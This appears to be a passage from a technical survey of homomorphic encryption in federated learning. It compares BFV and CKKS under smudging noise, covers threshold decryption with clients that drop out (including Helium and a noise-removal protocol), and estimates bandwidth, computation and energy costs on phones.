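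A modulus of 118 bits is also too long for polynomials with 4,096 coefficients, so the clients would need 8,192. Smudging noise of this size doesn't fit in a 64-bit machine word, so software takes longer to generate and add it. In t-of-n schemes, the Lagrange coefficients may enlarge the noise further.

#### Does CKKS suffer more than BFV?

Checri and colleagues argued that smudging makes CKKS much less attractive for joint decryption, because CKKS never rounds the noise away, so the result loses precision. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues disagreed in a study they presented in 2024 and posted online in February 2026, because CKKS can multiply its messages by a larger scale before encryption and BFV must also make room for the noise.

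Their formulas put the two schemes on equal terms. Suppose the clients scale the total to less than 1 and can accept an error of at most ε. If E is the largest final noise and t is the number of possible BFV results, the requirements are

BFV: modulus greater than 2·t·E + t²

CKKS: modulus greater than 2·E·(1/ε + 1)

At equal precision (t = 1/ε), these are almost the same until t² becomes the larger BFV term. With 32 clients, that happens at about 98 bits of precision, far more than model weights usually need.

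In their tests, CKKS gained an advantage sooner than the formulas suggest. At 60 bits of precision with 32 clients, its modulus was 21 bits shorter than BFV's, and the computation took 8.0 seconds with CKKS and 8.7 with BFV. At 45 bits with 16 clients, the CKKS modulus was 6 bits longer. The team's later tests used 20 bits of precision, which is closer to what federated learning needs. Both schemes then used a 120-bit modulus, but BFV took 38 seconds and CKKS took 53, partly because the large CKKS scale no longer fitted in a machine word. So smudging is no reason to rule out CKKS for averaging, although BFV was faster at ordinary precision.

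### Ways to get by with less noise

The smudging noise has to hide the noise of the most demanding computation that the parameters allow, which may include multiplications even if the clients' updates are only added. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed an application-aware version of IND-CPA-D, in which the participants fix the permitted computations beforehand. If these are only sums of 32 updates, the clients have to hide 28 bits of noise, as in the calculation above, and still need the 64 bits for smudging. The guarantee no longer applies if the server runs a different computation.

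Those 64 bits can shrink if the clients limit how many results they will ever decrypt. The argument uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Under this argument, Gaussian smudging noise needs to grow only with the square root of the number of decrypted values, rather than exponentially with λ. A model with a million weights that trains for 3,000 rounds produces 3 billion values. The square root is about 55,000, so smudging would add around 16 bits instead of 64, ignoring constant factors.

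However, the clients would have to count decryptions and change keys before reaching the limit. Exceeding it could make the scheme insecure, since Li and Micciancio proved that, for any k, an approximate scheme can be secure for k decryptions and completely insecure after one more. The Rényi argument also works best for attacks that would otherwise almost never succeed, such as recovering a key. It is harder to apply to IND-CPA-D, where an attacker who guesses is right half the time. The security proof for Tulva still requires very large noise, and Cini and colleagues leave smaller noise to future work.

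The key holders can also round the result inside a secure joint computation, so that nobody sees the value before rounding. Cini and colleagues note that the interactive scheme by Zyskind and colleagues avoids large noise this way. But all the key holders must be online to prepare the computation and again to decrypt, which is feasible for three hospitals but probably not for a hundred phones.

### Remembering the noise and taking it out again

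In September 2026, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues proposed an averaging protocol in which each client stores the noise it added to its ciphertext and removes it during decryption. Clients encrypt with their own secret keys. With a collective public key, which contains errors from every client, nobody would know the full noise in their own ciphertext.

During setup, each client picks a secret key, and the clients create zero-shares, which are random numbers that add up to zero. To create them, each client privately sends a random number to each of the others and keeps the number that makes its own set add up to zero. Its zero-share is the sum of the number it kept and the numbers it received.

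Suppose three clients again want the sum of 1, 2 and 3, with a modulus of 10,000 and a scale of 1,000. The public random number a is again 4,319. Client i has the secret s_i, the zero-share r_i, the message m_i and a small encryption noise e_i. It stores e_i and sends the server

b_i = −a·(s_i + r_i) + e_i + 1,000·m_i

| Client | Secret | Zero-share | Noise | Message | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
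| 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 9,183 |
| 2 | 1 | 6,100 | −1 | 2 | 1,780 |
| 3 | −1 | 1,400 | 3 | 3 | 722 |

The server adds the three numbers and gets 1,685 modulo 10,000. The zero-shares cancel, so the result is an encryption of 6 under the sum of the secrets, with noise 2 − 1 + 3 = 4.

To decrypt, each client computes a·s_i, subtracts its stored noise and adds a small fresh noise. If the fresh noises are 1, 2 and −1, the shares are 4,318, 4,322 and −4,323. Adding them to 1,685 gives 6,002, which rounds to 6. The remaining 2 is the sum of the fresh noises and reveals nothing about the original 4. Because the original noise has been subtracted, the fresh noise doesn't have to hide it and can be as small as the noise in ordinary encryption.

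The zero-shares prevent the leak that affects the usual multi-key schemes. Client 1's ciphertext and decryption share add up to 3,501 instead of 1,001, which would reveal the message 1. The clients also need a new value of a each time they encrypt with the same secrets.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove that the protocol protects updates even if the server colludes with all but one of the clients, as long as everyone follows it. The method supports only weighted sums, because clients must know exactly how the server combined their noise. Each client must also store one noise value per weight until the round ends.

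#### How much it saves

With 32 clients, the final noise takes up about 9 bits instead of 97. Each client also uploads one ciphertext component instead of two, because everyone already knows a. According to the team's formulas, ciphertexts under a collective key are about 8 times as large at 20 bits of precision and 3.3 times as large at 128 bits.

They tested both methods with 32 clients and random updates of about 16.4 million weights. The times below combine the work of one client and the server.

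| | New protocol, BFV | Collective key, BFV | New protocol, CKKS | Collective key, CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 21 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| Upload per weight | 42 bits | 240 bits | 42 bits | 240 bits |
| Encryption | 2.56 s | 6.45 s | 2.53 s | 12.61 s |
| Aggregation | 1.42 s | 2.44 s | 1.43 s | 3.13 s |
| Decryption | 2.13 s | 28.76 s | 2.34 s | 37.29 s |
| Total | 6.12 s | 37.65 s | 6.35 s | 53.03 s |

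The new protocol was about six times as fast with BFV and eight times as fast with CKKS. Most of the speedup came from decryption, where clients no longer had to generate the large noise. The upload shrank by a factor of nearly six with BFV, rather than eight, because the t² term in the BFV formula becomes important once the noise is small.

The tests ran on one thread of an Intel Xeon server and excluded network delays. They compared the protocol with full 2^λ smudging, so the protocol's advantage would be smaller over a scheme that safely limited the number of decryptions.

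### Does it work for phones?

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues designed the protocol for institutions, but they suggest that it also suits devices that come and go if the clients repeat the setup each round. Their measurements support part of this claim, since the setup's computation would add little to a round. It took a client 14 milliseconds in a group of 32 and less than three-quarters of a second in a group of 512, even at the slowest settings.

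The communication is harder because, as in ATASSES, every client has to send a private message to every other client, and all of them have to stay online until the exchange is complete. Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the server would have to relay the messages in encrypted form, and the phones would first need to exchange keys.

Repeating the setup lets a different group take part in the next round, but it doesn't help if a client drops out during the current one. Suppose client 3 in the example completes the setup but drops out before uploading its ciphertext. The server adds the other two ciphertexts and gets 963. Clients 1 and 2 then send their decryption shares, which bring the total to 9,603 instead of roughly 3,000, because their zero-shares don't cancel without client 3's.

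A collective key works better if client 3 misses an upload, because the client would only have to return for the decryption. In the new protocol, client 3 would have to upload something, such as an encryption of zero, before anyone could get a result.

If client 3 uploads its update and then disappears, its decryption share is missing and the total comes to 325 instead of 6,002. This failure may be avoidable, since a client's share doesn't depend on the encrypted sum. If the server is allowed to learn the total, a phone could compute its share early, send it with its update, and then go offline. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues mention computing shares in advance to save time, but not to handle dropouts.

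Even then, every phone that finishes the setup must upload, so large groups would often fail, as they do with n-of-n decryption. Rerunning the setup without the missing phone would carry the same risk as any other retry, because if that phone's messages arrived late, the server could subtract one sum from the other.

In principle, the remaining clients could repair the sum, because together they know every number they exchanged with client 3 and can use those numbers to work out its zero-share. But every remaining client would have to reply, and the server could read client 3's update if its messages arrived later. The protocol includes no such repair step. For now it suits hospitals much better, since they can set up once, keep their stored noise during an outage and finish the round when everyone is back.

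## Can the computation go on while devices leave and return?

A group that trains on encrypted data may use the same collective key for hours or days. The server needs the key holders' help throughout, first to create evaluation keys and later to decrypt results. Over that time, almost every device will go offline, and most will return. Unlike a single failed decryption, this churn makes interrupted clients repeat work and gradually changes the group's membership.

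*Helium* (Mouchet, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) presents software for computing on many parties' encrypted data while their devices leave and return. The clients can be weak devices with a few hundred megabytes of memory, whose contents are lost whenever they crash, and they don't all have to be online together. Only the server, called the helper, must stay online. The design assumes the helper is honest-but-curious and at most t − 1 clients collude with it.

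### A server that tracks who is online

Helium uses the t-of-n method in which clients must know beforehand who else is taking part, so the attempt fails if one of them leaves. The helper reduces this risk by choosing the participants at the last moment from the clients that are online. If one still drops out, the helper tries again with a different group.

In every step that needs the secret key, the clients jointly compute a·s + e, where s is the collective secret, a is a public number and e is a small noise term. To make a public key, they all derive the same random a from a public seed, and to decrypt, they use the ciphertext's c1 as a. The helper can therefore put key generation and decryption tasks in one queue. For each task, it picks t clients and sends them a short description with the list of participants. Each client multiplies its key share by its coefficient and by a, adds noise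 and returns the result. The helper adds the t results and marks the task as complete in a log that all the clients can read.

A client that returns after a crash reads this log and carries out any unfinished task that lists it as a participant. It needs only the data in its permanent storage, mainly its key share and a private seed for generating random numbers. With the settings of the team's main test, a key share takes up about 56 kilobytes.

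If a client doesn't answer in time, the helper works through the rest of its queue before returning to the overdue task, since the client may have reconnected and answered by then. If the client still hasn't answered, the helper marks the task as failed and assigns it again. In the earlier example of 80 phones, where 45% of attempts succeed, the helper would need about 2.2 attempts on average.

Retrying an n-of-n decryption without the missing client was dangerous because the server could get two different sums and subtract one from the other. In Helium, the missing client's data stays in the sum, so both attempts decrypt the same result and subtraction reveals nothing. But the clients' shares can still expose the key.

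### How a repeated share leaks the key

Mouchet and colleagues found two leaks that earlier security proofs had missed, because those proofs assumed that every client performs each step exactly once.

One such case occurs when a client crashes while sending a share. In the toy example with a modulus of 10,007, any two of the three clients could decrypt. Suppose the helper picks clients 1 and 2. Client 1 multiplies its key share, 3,301, by its coefficient, 2, and by c1, which is 4,321, and gets 7,292. It adds noise of 2 and sends 7,294, but loses its connection before receiving confirmation that the message arrived. It restarts with an empty memory, computes the share again with new noise of −3, and sends 7,289.

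The server can average the two numbers to get 7,291.5, which is closer to 7,292 than either number. Each further crash gives it another number to average. Once it knows the exact value, it can divide by 2 and by 4,321 to recover client 1's key share.

Averaging k repeats of a share reduces its noise by a factor of √k. The shares that clients send during key generation are the most exposed, because their noise typically has a standard deviation of only 3.2. Several hundred repeats of one share would be enough to round away the noise in all 4,096 coefficients. Full smudging noise in a decryption share is too large to average out with any feasible number of repeats.

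The other leak comes from the retry itself. Suppose client 2 drops out and the helper repeats the task with clients 1 and 3. Client 1's coefficient changes from 2 to 3/2, so its noiseless share changes from 7,292 to 5,469. With noises of 2 and −1, it has now sent 7,294 and 5,468. The server knows both coefficients and can compute

3 × 7,294 − 4 × 5,468 = 10

The large secret parts cancel and leave only a small combination of the noises. Two random numbers modulo 10,007 would almost never give such a small result, so the shares are clearly related. The security proof depends on each share looking random, so it no longer applies. Each retry gives the server another noisy equation about the same secret, though this doesn't reveal the key immediately.

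### Making repeats safe

Mouchet and colleagues control where the random numbers come from, instead of having clients save every share to permanent storage and resend it after a crash. Saving every share would use up storage that small devices may not have, and it wouldn't help when a retry involves different participants.

Each client generates its noise from its private seed, the task description and the list of participants. If client 1 crashes and repeats the same task with the same partner, it generates the same noise of 2 and sends 7,294 again, which gives the server no new information. If the list of participants changes, the noise changes too.

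New noise alone would not stop the second leak, so the public number a must also change with the list. During key generation, the clients can do this by including the list when they derive a from a public seed. During decryption, a is already part of an existing ciphertext, so the clients add a fresh encryption of zero, which changes both components of the ciphertext but not the message.

In the toy example, the encrypted sum was (1686, 4321) and the collective secret was 1. The pair (6913, 3096) is an encryption of zero, because 6,913 + 3,096 leaves a remainder of 2, which is noise. Adding it to the encrypted sum gives (8599, 7417), which still decrypts to 6 because 8,599 + 7,417 leaves a remainder of 6,009. But client 1 now multiplies its key share by 7,417 instead of 4,321, so the server can no longer cancel the secret parts of client 1's two decryption shares. All the clients can derive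 the same encryption of zero from the public seed and the new list, so the helper doesn't have to send them a new ciphertext.

Cryptographers call a protocol resettable if it stays secure when its participants restart and repeat their steps. The changes make Helium resettable against a helper that follows the protocol. If a late share arrives, both attempts might still finish, and the server would then have two decryptions of the same result with different smudging noise. Clients that add less noise because they limit the number of decryptions should therefore count both.

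According to Helium's page on pkg.go.dev (2024), a directory of software written in the Go language, the public release of April 2024 does not fully implement the design's secure handling of failures. Users must also create the t-of-n key shares themselves, and the developers advise against using the software in production.

### Thirty clients that keep crashing

The main test of churn used 30 clients, each in its own software container with 128 megabytes of memory. The clients all ran on one machine and the helper on another. The team limited each connection to 100 megabits per second, added a 30-millisecond delay, and then killed and restarted clients at random. A crashed client came back after 20 seconds on average. The tests used thresholds of 10, 16 and 20.

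Helium multiplied a secret 512 × 512 matrix by a secret vector 8.3 times per second with 40 failures a minute across the group. Mouchet and colleagues say this is about 1,500 times as fast as an existing system for joint computation running without churn, but they tested the existing systems with at most ten parties.

Each product in this run was like a single prediction rather than a step of training, because the matrix represented a linear model that the group had already trained and one client supplied the vector. The matrix never changed, the helper already had it in encrypted form, and the clients started with their key shares in place. Training would have to update the encrypted weights repeatedly, with many more multiplications in a row.

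The failure rate shows how much the result depends on the threshold. With 40 failures a minute and an average absence of 20 seconds, about 13 clients are offline at any moment and 17 are online. If clients fail independently, the group has enough members online this often:

| Threshold | Time with enough clients online | Colluders a dishonest server needs to decrypt two different sums |
|---|---|---|
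| 10 of 30 | 99.6% | 0 |
| 16 of 30 | 67% | 2 |
| 20 of 30 | 15% | 10 |

Speeds like 8.3 products per second probably require the lowest threshold. At that threshold, a dishonest server could ask two separate groups of ten clients to decrypt two different sums, even if no client colluded with it. Mouchet and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server is honest-but-curious. They consider proofs of correct behaviour still too demanding for such weak clients.

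As long as enough clients were online on average, Helium ran almost as fast as in the team's ideal case, where failures cause delays only when fewer than t clients are online. Most crashes had little effect because the client had already sent its share or had no part in the current task.

The test's clients came and went much faster than phones do, staying online for an average of 25 seconds and away for 20. If phones are available for ten minutes and then away for eight hours, only about 2% are online at any moment. A group would then need about 490 phones to have ten online on average. With a threshold of ten, a server that enrolled ten phones of its own could decrypt everything. Retries can't solve this, because the threshold applies to the whole group, including the phones that are offline.

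### Three gigabytes of keys on a small device

Training on encrypted data requires evaluation keys for rotation as well as the one for multiplication. The rotation keys let the server rotate the list of numbers inside a ciphertext, for example to add up the entries, and each rotation distance needs its own key. In the usual description of the protocol, a client prepares its contributions to all these keys at once and sends them in a single message.

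Mouchet and colleagues put that message at about 3 gigabytes per client for one neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. In Helium, a client prepares its contribution to one key, sends it and clears the memory before starting on the next, so it needs only about 64 megabytes of memory. A client that contributes to every key still uploads all 3 gigabytes, which takes about four minutes at 100 megabits per second and 40 minutes at 10. With a threshold of 10 out of 30, the helper could spread the work so that each client contributes to only a third of the keys and uploads about 1 gigabyte.

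Short tasks also work better when devices leave and return, since a crash interrupts work on only one key. The helper can start computing when the keys for the first operations are ready, while clients work on the rest. Mouchet (2023) explains in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* that a member that connects late can download the finished public keys. None of this is necessary when the server only adds updates.

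### When the members change

Unlike a Helium group member that connects late, a new client has no share of the secret key. It can still contribute data, because anyone can encrypt under the collective public key, but it has to trust the existing key holders to protect that data and to be available for decryption.

This arrangement fails as the original members leave for good. Suppose 67 of 100 clients must help decrypt, and 1% of the remaining members leave permanently after each round. After 40 rounds, fewer than 67 would be left on average, and the data would be unreadable even if all of them were online. New clients need key shares to replace those lost when members leave. Threshold systems often make no provision for clients who join after setup, as *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) points out.

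Existing holders can create a new share without reconstructing the key. In the toy example, clients 1 and 2 hold 3,301 and 6,601, which lie on a line. A new client 4 needs the value of that line at x = 4, which is

3 × 6,601 − 2 × 3,301 = 13,201

or 3,194 modulo 10,007. If the two clients simply sent client 4 these products, it could divide by 3 and −2 and learn their shares. They therefore agree on a random number, say 5,000. Client 1 adds it to its product and sends 8,405, while client 2 subtracts it and sends 4,796. The two numbers add up to the same 13,201, but neither reveals a share. Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, in *Mario*, include a joining procedure of this kind, in which t existing holders help each newcomer.

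But departed members still have their old shares. If one member leaves and another joins after each of 100 rounds, 200 parties will have held valid shares, and any 67 of them could rebuild the key. The current members can prevent this by refreshing their shares. They jointly create a random line that equals zero at x = 0, and each adds the line's value at its own x to its share. If the line is 1,000x, clients 1 and 2 now hold 4,301 and 8,601. These still give the collective secret, since 2 × 4,301 − 8,601 = 1. But combining client 1's new share with client 3's old one, 9,901, gives 1,501.

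The public key stays the same after a refresh, so existing ciphertexts remain usable. Members must delete their old shares, because 67 old shares from the same period would still reveal the key. A member who was offline for the refresh comes back with a useless share and must get a new one the same way a newcomer does.

### A new key for every round

Another option is to discard the key after each round and make a new one with whoever is present. In *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026), clients repeat the whole setup every round, including the exchange of key shares. The paper describes the overhead as negligible next to local training and network communication, but Mouchet and colleagues consider both refreshing the shares and starting a new session too demanding for weak clients.

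Both can be right, because the cost depends on the size of the group. Every client has to send every other client a message as long as the secret key. For the earlier example of summing 32 updates with full smudging noise, the key had 8,192 coefficients and a modulus of 118 bits, which comes to about 120 kilobytes. Larger groups need a slightly longer modulus, but at the same key size the setup would cost roughly this much:

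| Clients | Private messages | Upload per client | Data the server relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.1 MB | 11 MB |
| 100 | 9,900 | 12 MB | 1.2 GB |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 120 MB | 120 GB |

Under the same settings, an encrypted update for a model with a million weights is about 30 megabytes. The setup therefore adds little for ten institutions, but for 1,000 phones it is four times as large as the update. If a phone leaves after sending only some of its messages, the others must agree to exclude it before they can finalize the key.

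Cross-device training is the hardest case because the server selects different phones for each round. If it picks 100 at random from a million, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them will take part in the next round. The old group could pass the key on by having 67 of its members each split their share among the 100 new phones. That takes 6,700 messages, only about a third fewer than the 9,900 needed to create a new key. The old group would also have to stay online until the new one is ready.

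When clients encrypt only their updates, they don't need to pass on the key, because the group decrypts the sum at the end of the round and no ciphertext has to be kept. The next group can use a new key. In training on encrypted data, the data and the model stay encrypted under the same key, so the work is lost if the key holders leave without passing it on. But if groups pass the key on for thousands of rounds, a server that finds 67 colluders in any one of them can read everything encrypted under that key.

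Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the key to a set of fairly stable servers instead of the clients. A new phone only has to encrypt and send its update, and can then leave. The servers use the joining and refreshing procedures among themselves. This makes it much easier to handle devices that come and go, but users have to trust that fewer than t of the servers collude.

### Does good accuracy show that dropouts are under control?

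*An Ultra-Robust Privacy Preserving Scheme for Federated Learning using Distributed Homomorphic Encryption* (Mastour, Sliman and colleagues, 2026) proposes RRFL-DHE, a system for training with encrypted updates. It combines a key split among the clients with threshold secret sharing and a "dropout management protocol" meant to keep training going when clients disappear. The security proof assumes an honest-but-curious server.

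The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard collections of small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, with different mixtures of pictures on different clients. The models were a support vector machine (a fairly simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network. Accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary federated averaging and was about 15% higher than with xMK-CKKS, the scheme by Ma and colleagues in which clients encrypt under the sum of their public keys.

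The small difference from ordinary averaging shows that encryption did little harm to the model. It is much weaker evidence about dropouts, because any scheme that decrypts the sum accurately should produce nearly the same model when everyone stays. Encryption barely reduced accuracy in Ma and colleagues' own test, where nobody dropped out, so the 15% gap is unlikely to come from encryption alone. Dropouts could explain the gap, since xMK-CKKS needs every client for decryption and a failed round leaves the model unchanged, but so could differences in the settings.

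A convincing test of dropout handling would vary how many clients leave and when, especially between upload and decryption. It would count the rounds that finish and measure the extra time and traffic. It would also have clients crash and resend their shares, because the repeated shares can leak the key even when the scheme recovers the correct sum every time. Threshold secret sharing by itself handles only absences within a fixed group, so a test for a population of phones would also have to replace key holders during training and measure the time and traffic needed to give the new ones their shares.

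## What does encryption cost a phone?

A phone that stays online for a whole round still has to encrypt its update, upload it and perhaps help decrypt the sum. Suppose the model has one million weights of 16 bits each, or 2 megabytes (MB) in total. Without encryption, the phone downloads the model at the start of the round and uploads an update of the same size at the end.

### From 2 megabytes to 512

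Paillier, the older additive scheme, makes the update enormous if the client encrypts each weight separately. Its public key contains a number n, the product of two large primes, and another number g. Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024), in *PriVeriFL*, give the formula. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a random number r and computes

c = g^m · r^n modulo n²

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their exponents, so the product decrypts to the sum of the messages. But each ciphertext is a number modulo n², so it is twice as long as n. If n has 2,048 bits, every ciphertext has 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, however short the message is. A million weights, each encrypted separately, therefore take up 512 MB.

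The ciphertext expansion, which is the encrypted size divided by the original size, is 256 here. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the phone would need almost seven minutes to send its update, while a whole round of Gboard training takes two or three minutes. A longer modulus makes the upload larger. *Distributed additive encryption and quantization for privacy preserving federated deep learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives 3,072 bits as the length needed for 128-bit security, which would bring the upload to 768 MB.

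### Filling a lattice ciphertext

A lattice ciphertext is also long, but it holds thousands of numbers. In BFV, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, and the client can put one weight in each coefficient of the message. With a 60-bit modulus, each weight takes up 60 bits in each polynomial, or 120 bits in all. The encrypted update is 15 MB, 7.5 times its unencrypted size.

A 60-bit modulus is long enough to add the updates of 32 clients if they use no smudging noise. The sum of 32 16-bit numbers needs 21 bits and the ciphertext noise needs up to about 28, leaving a few bits spare. Smudging, which keeps the decrypted sum from exposing the key, adds about 64 bits. The modulus is then 124 bits long, each weight takes 248 bits, and the update grows to 31 MB. If the clients limit the number of decryptions and need only 16 extra bits, the update is 19 MB.

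CKKS can double these figures. In its usual packing, a ciphertext with 8,192 coefficients has only 4,096 slots, so a client that puts one weight in each slot uploads 30 MB without smudging and 62 MB with it. Slots let the server multiply two encrypted lists entry by entry, but a server that only adds doesn't need them. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues skip this packing in their comparison of BFV and CKKS so that both schemes can use every coefficient. A client can also avoid the doubling by putting two weights in each slot, as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number.

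Software may also store ciphertexts less compactly than these calculations assume. *Zeppelin* (Islam, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a 104-bit modulus but stores each coefficient in four 32-bit words, which makes a ciphertext 23% larger than necessary.

### Are these parameters safe?

A longer modulus needs longer polynomials to stay secure. The tables of safe lengths in use in late 2026 come from *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, published in 2024. For 128-bit security and secret coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, they allow:

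| Coefficients | Longest modulus |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 53 bits |
| 4,096 | 106 bits |
| 8,192 | 214 bits |
| 16,384 | 430 bits |

The 60-bit modulus therefore needs 4,096 coefficients and the 124-bit modulus needs 8,192. The longer ciphertext hardly changes the size of the update, because it also holds more weights. But it raises the minimum a phone can send from 61 kilobytes to 254, even if the message is a single number.

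The 109-bit limit for 4,096 coefficients, which many libraries still use, comes from earlier tables in the 2018 *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*. The community's *Security Guidelines* page describes that document as guidance and not a formal standard, despite its title. Islam and colleagues ran a current estimation tool on the 109-bit default of Microsoft's SEAL library and got about 125 bits of security, slightly below the target. Their own 104-bit modulus reached 131.5 bits.

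A formal standard for fully homomorphic encryption is being drafted. ISO's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 2*, which covers BFV and how to choose its parameters, was still a draft in June 2026. *Information security* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows the part on approximate schemes like CKKS as a final draft.

The tables don't cover attacks that use decrypted results, so a modulus can pass this check and still leave too little room for smudging noise.

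### Helping to decrypt

Under a collective key, some or all of the clients must help decrypt the sum as well as send encrypted updates. Estimates of a phone's workload often count only the updates. Each client that helps decrypt downloads c1, half of the summed ciphertext, and sends back a decryption share. The share contains one number for every weight in the model, each as long as the modulus.

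For a helper, the whole round looks like this:

| | No encryption | 60-bit modulus, no smudging | 124-bit modulus, full smudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the model | 2 MB | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Upload the update | 2 MB | 15 MB | 31 MB |
| Download c1 of the sum | – | 7.5 MB | 15.5 MB |
| Upload the decryption share | – | 7.5 MB | 15.5 MB |
| Total | 4 MB | 32 MB | 64 MB |

The middle column is only for comparison, because shares without smudging noise aren't safe. The table leaves out the messages that set up the key.

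With full smudging, a helper uploads 46.5 MB instead of 2 MB. At 10 megabits per second, that takes 37 seconds instead of less than two, so the phone is more likely to lose its connection during the upload. If the threshold is 67 out of 100, the other 33 phones can skip the last two steps, but only if the server can determine early enough which phones will help.

Helpers can shorten their shares by leaving out the lowest bits, as Tulva's key holders do. In the example with 32 clients, each client's smudging noise is about 92 bits long. Dropping the lowest 90 bits of a share would add an error smaller than the noise already there. That would leave 34 of the 124 bits and shrink the share from 15.5 MB to about 4.3 MB. Rounding this way doesn't weaken the protection, because the client adds the noise first.

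Tolerating dropouts can add much more overhead than this saves. In ATASSES, the method in which clients encrypt their shares a second time, the 15.5 MB share grows to at least 62 MB, because clients send twice as many numbers, each more than twice as long. Every client that sends a share sends the extra data, even if nobody drops out.

### How long does encryption take?

The calculations themselves are fairly quick, even on weak hardware. Islam and colleagues ran BFV on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors, with an Arm Cortex-M55 core. Encrypting 4,096 values into one ciphertext with a public key took 8.81 milliseconds. A million weights would fill 245 ciphertexts and take 2.2 seconds to encrypt.

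The chip used less than 500 kilobytes of memory. A larger model doesn't need more, as long as the device sends each ciphertext before starting on the next. Key setup for training on encrypted data can need far more memory.

| Processor | Scheme | Values per ciphertext | Time per ciphertext | Time for a million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | CKKS | 2,048 | 737 ms | 6 minutes |
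| Cortex-A7, 494 MHz | CKKS | 2,048 | 77 ms | 38 seconds |
| Cortex-M55, 800 MHz | BFV | 4,096 | 8.81 ms | 2.2 seconds |
| Intel Xeon server, one thread | BFV | 8,192 | 3.2 ms | 0.4 seconds |

The last column is scaled up from shorter tests, except for the Xeon figure, which is scaled down from a longer one. The first two rows are 2021 results from SEAL-Embedded, an earlier library for small devices, and the last row comes from tests by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. None of the processors was in a phone. The Cortex-A7 comes closest, since cheap smartphones once used it, but a current phone should be much faster.

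The rows also differ in software and encryption scheme, so they don't show how much faster one chip is than another. Islam and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running two versions of the main polynomial calculation on the same chip. Instructions that handle four numbers at once, together with a better order of operations, made encryption with a secret key 1.84 times as fast.

Their settings would need some changes for federated learning. The messages can take only 65,537 different values, so a sum of several 16-bit weights would wrap round. The 104-bit modulus is also too short for full smudging. Judging by the number of operations, a 124-bit modulus with 8,192 coefficients would make encryption perhaps a third slower, but it would still take only about three seconds.

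The time a phone needs to compute a decryption share is harder to estimate, because the measurements with full smudging noise come from servers. On a single Xeon thread, one client's part of the decryption took 1.8 seconds when scaled to a million weights. This is more than four times as long as encryption, mostly because the noise is large.

Generating random numbers can be a bottleneck on small devices even without smudging. In *TFHE-SBC*, Matsumoto, Nozaki and colleagues (2025) timed encryption on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a computer the size of a stick of gum. With existing software, generating the small random errors took 83% of the time, and multiplying polynomials took less than 1%. Mainly by changing how the device generates random numbers, they cut the time per ciphertext from 46.1 milliseconds to 3.1.

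They worked with TFHE, whose basic ciphertext holds one bit, and their results show how wasteful it is to leave a ciphertext nearly empty. Encrypting 1,024 bits one at a time took 7.7 seconds and produced 4 MB of ciphertext. Packed into one ciphertext, the same bits took up 8 KB. Encrypting the example model's 16 million bits one at a time would take 33 hours and produce 65 GB of ciphertext.

### Does it drain the battery?

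Encrypting the million weights would use about 0.15 joules on the Cortex-M55, while a phone battery holds roughly 50,000 joules. Islam and colleagues estimated this energy by multiplying the running time by a power of 71 milliwatts. They took that power from the chip's data sheet, and it covers only the processor core.

Running time is a poor guide to energy use, as *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains. A phone that splits the work among four cores may finish in a quarter of the time but use about as much energy. A powerful chip may finish sooner than a small one and still use more energy.

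Matsumoto and colleagues report that their device used 5 millijoules to produce one packed ciphertext. That works out at an average of 1.6 watts, more than 20 times the data-sheet figure for the Cortex-M55. Even at that power, 2.2 seconds of encryption would use 3.5 joules, less than 0.01% of the phone's battery.

Neither figure includes training or the radio, which has to send 46.5 MB instead of 2 MB. But since phones usually train while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, the extra traffic mostly adds time.

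### Phones that ask and phones that train

Some phones already use homomorphic encryption for private lookups, which are much easier than training. The phone encrypts a short query, such as a caller's number, and the server computes an encrypted answer without decrypting the query.

*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) gives timings for a similar task. HEIR is Google's software for turning ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A client encrypts 82 numbers describing a card payment, and the server runs a small neural network on them to check for fraud. The query fits in one CKKS ciphertext. On an ordinary computer processor, encryption took 19 milliseconds, the server's calculation took 2 seconds and decryption took half a millisecond. These times exclude network time and a one-off setup in which each user generates and uploads keys.

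The phone in a lookup holds the whole secret key and decrypts the answer itself. It needs no decryption shares from other phones, and if it goes offline, only its own query fails. It can also keep the answer private, so the server never receives a decrypted result that might expose the key. The tests on small chips assume this kind of client too. They are good evidence that a phone can encrypt an update quickly, but they don't cover the joint decryption that federated learning needs.

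### Packing several weights together

The simplest way to shrink a Paillier upload is to put many weights in each message. Suppose one client has the weights 12 and 34 and another has 55 and 21. The clients write their weights as 012034 and 055021, with a spare zero in front of each weight. The sum is 067055, which splits into the correct totals, 67 and 55. The spare digit keeps a total above 99 from carrying into the digits of the next total.

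BatchCrypt, a system from 2020, applied this idea to federated learning. Clients first quantise their updates, rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values, and then encrypt them in batches. In the example with 32 clients, each 16-bit weight needs 21 bits, so a 2,048-bit message holds 97 weights. The upload falls from 512 MB to 5.3 MB, which is smaller than any of the lattice uploads above.

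But Paillier remains slow, because each encryption raises a very long number to a very large power. Zhu and colleagues say that BatchCrypt requires a huge amount of computation on the client, and Wang and colleagues say that its rounding and clipping of updates can reduce accuracy. BatchCrypt's clients also share one secret key, which leaves them vulnerable to collusion. A large quantum computer could break Paillier.

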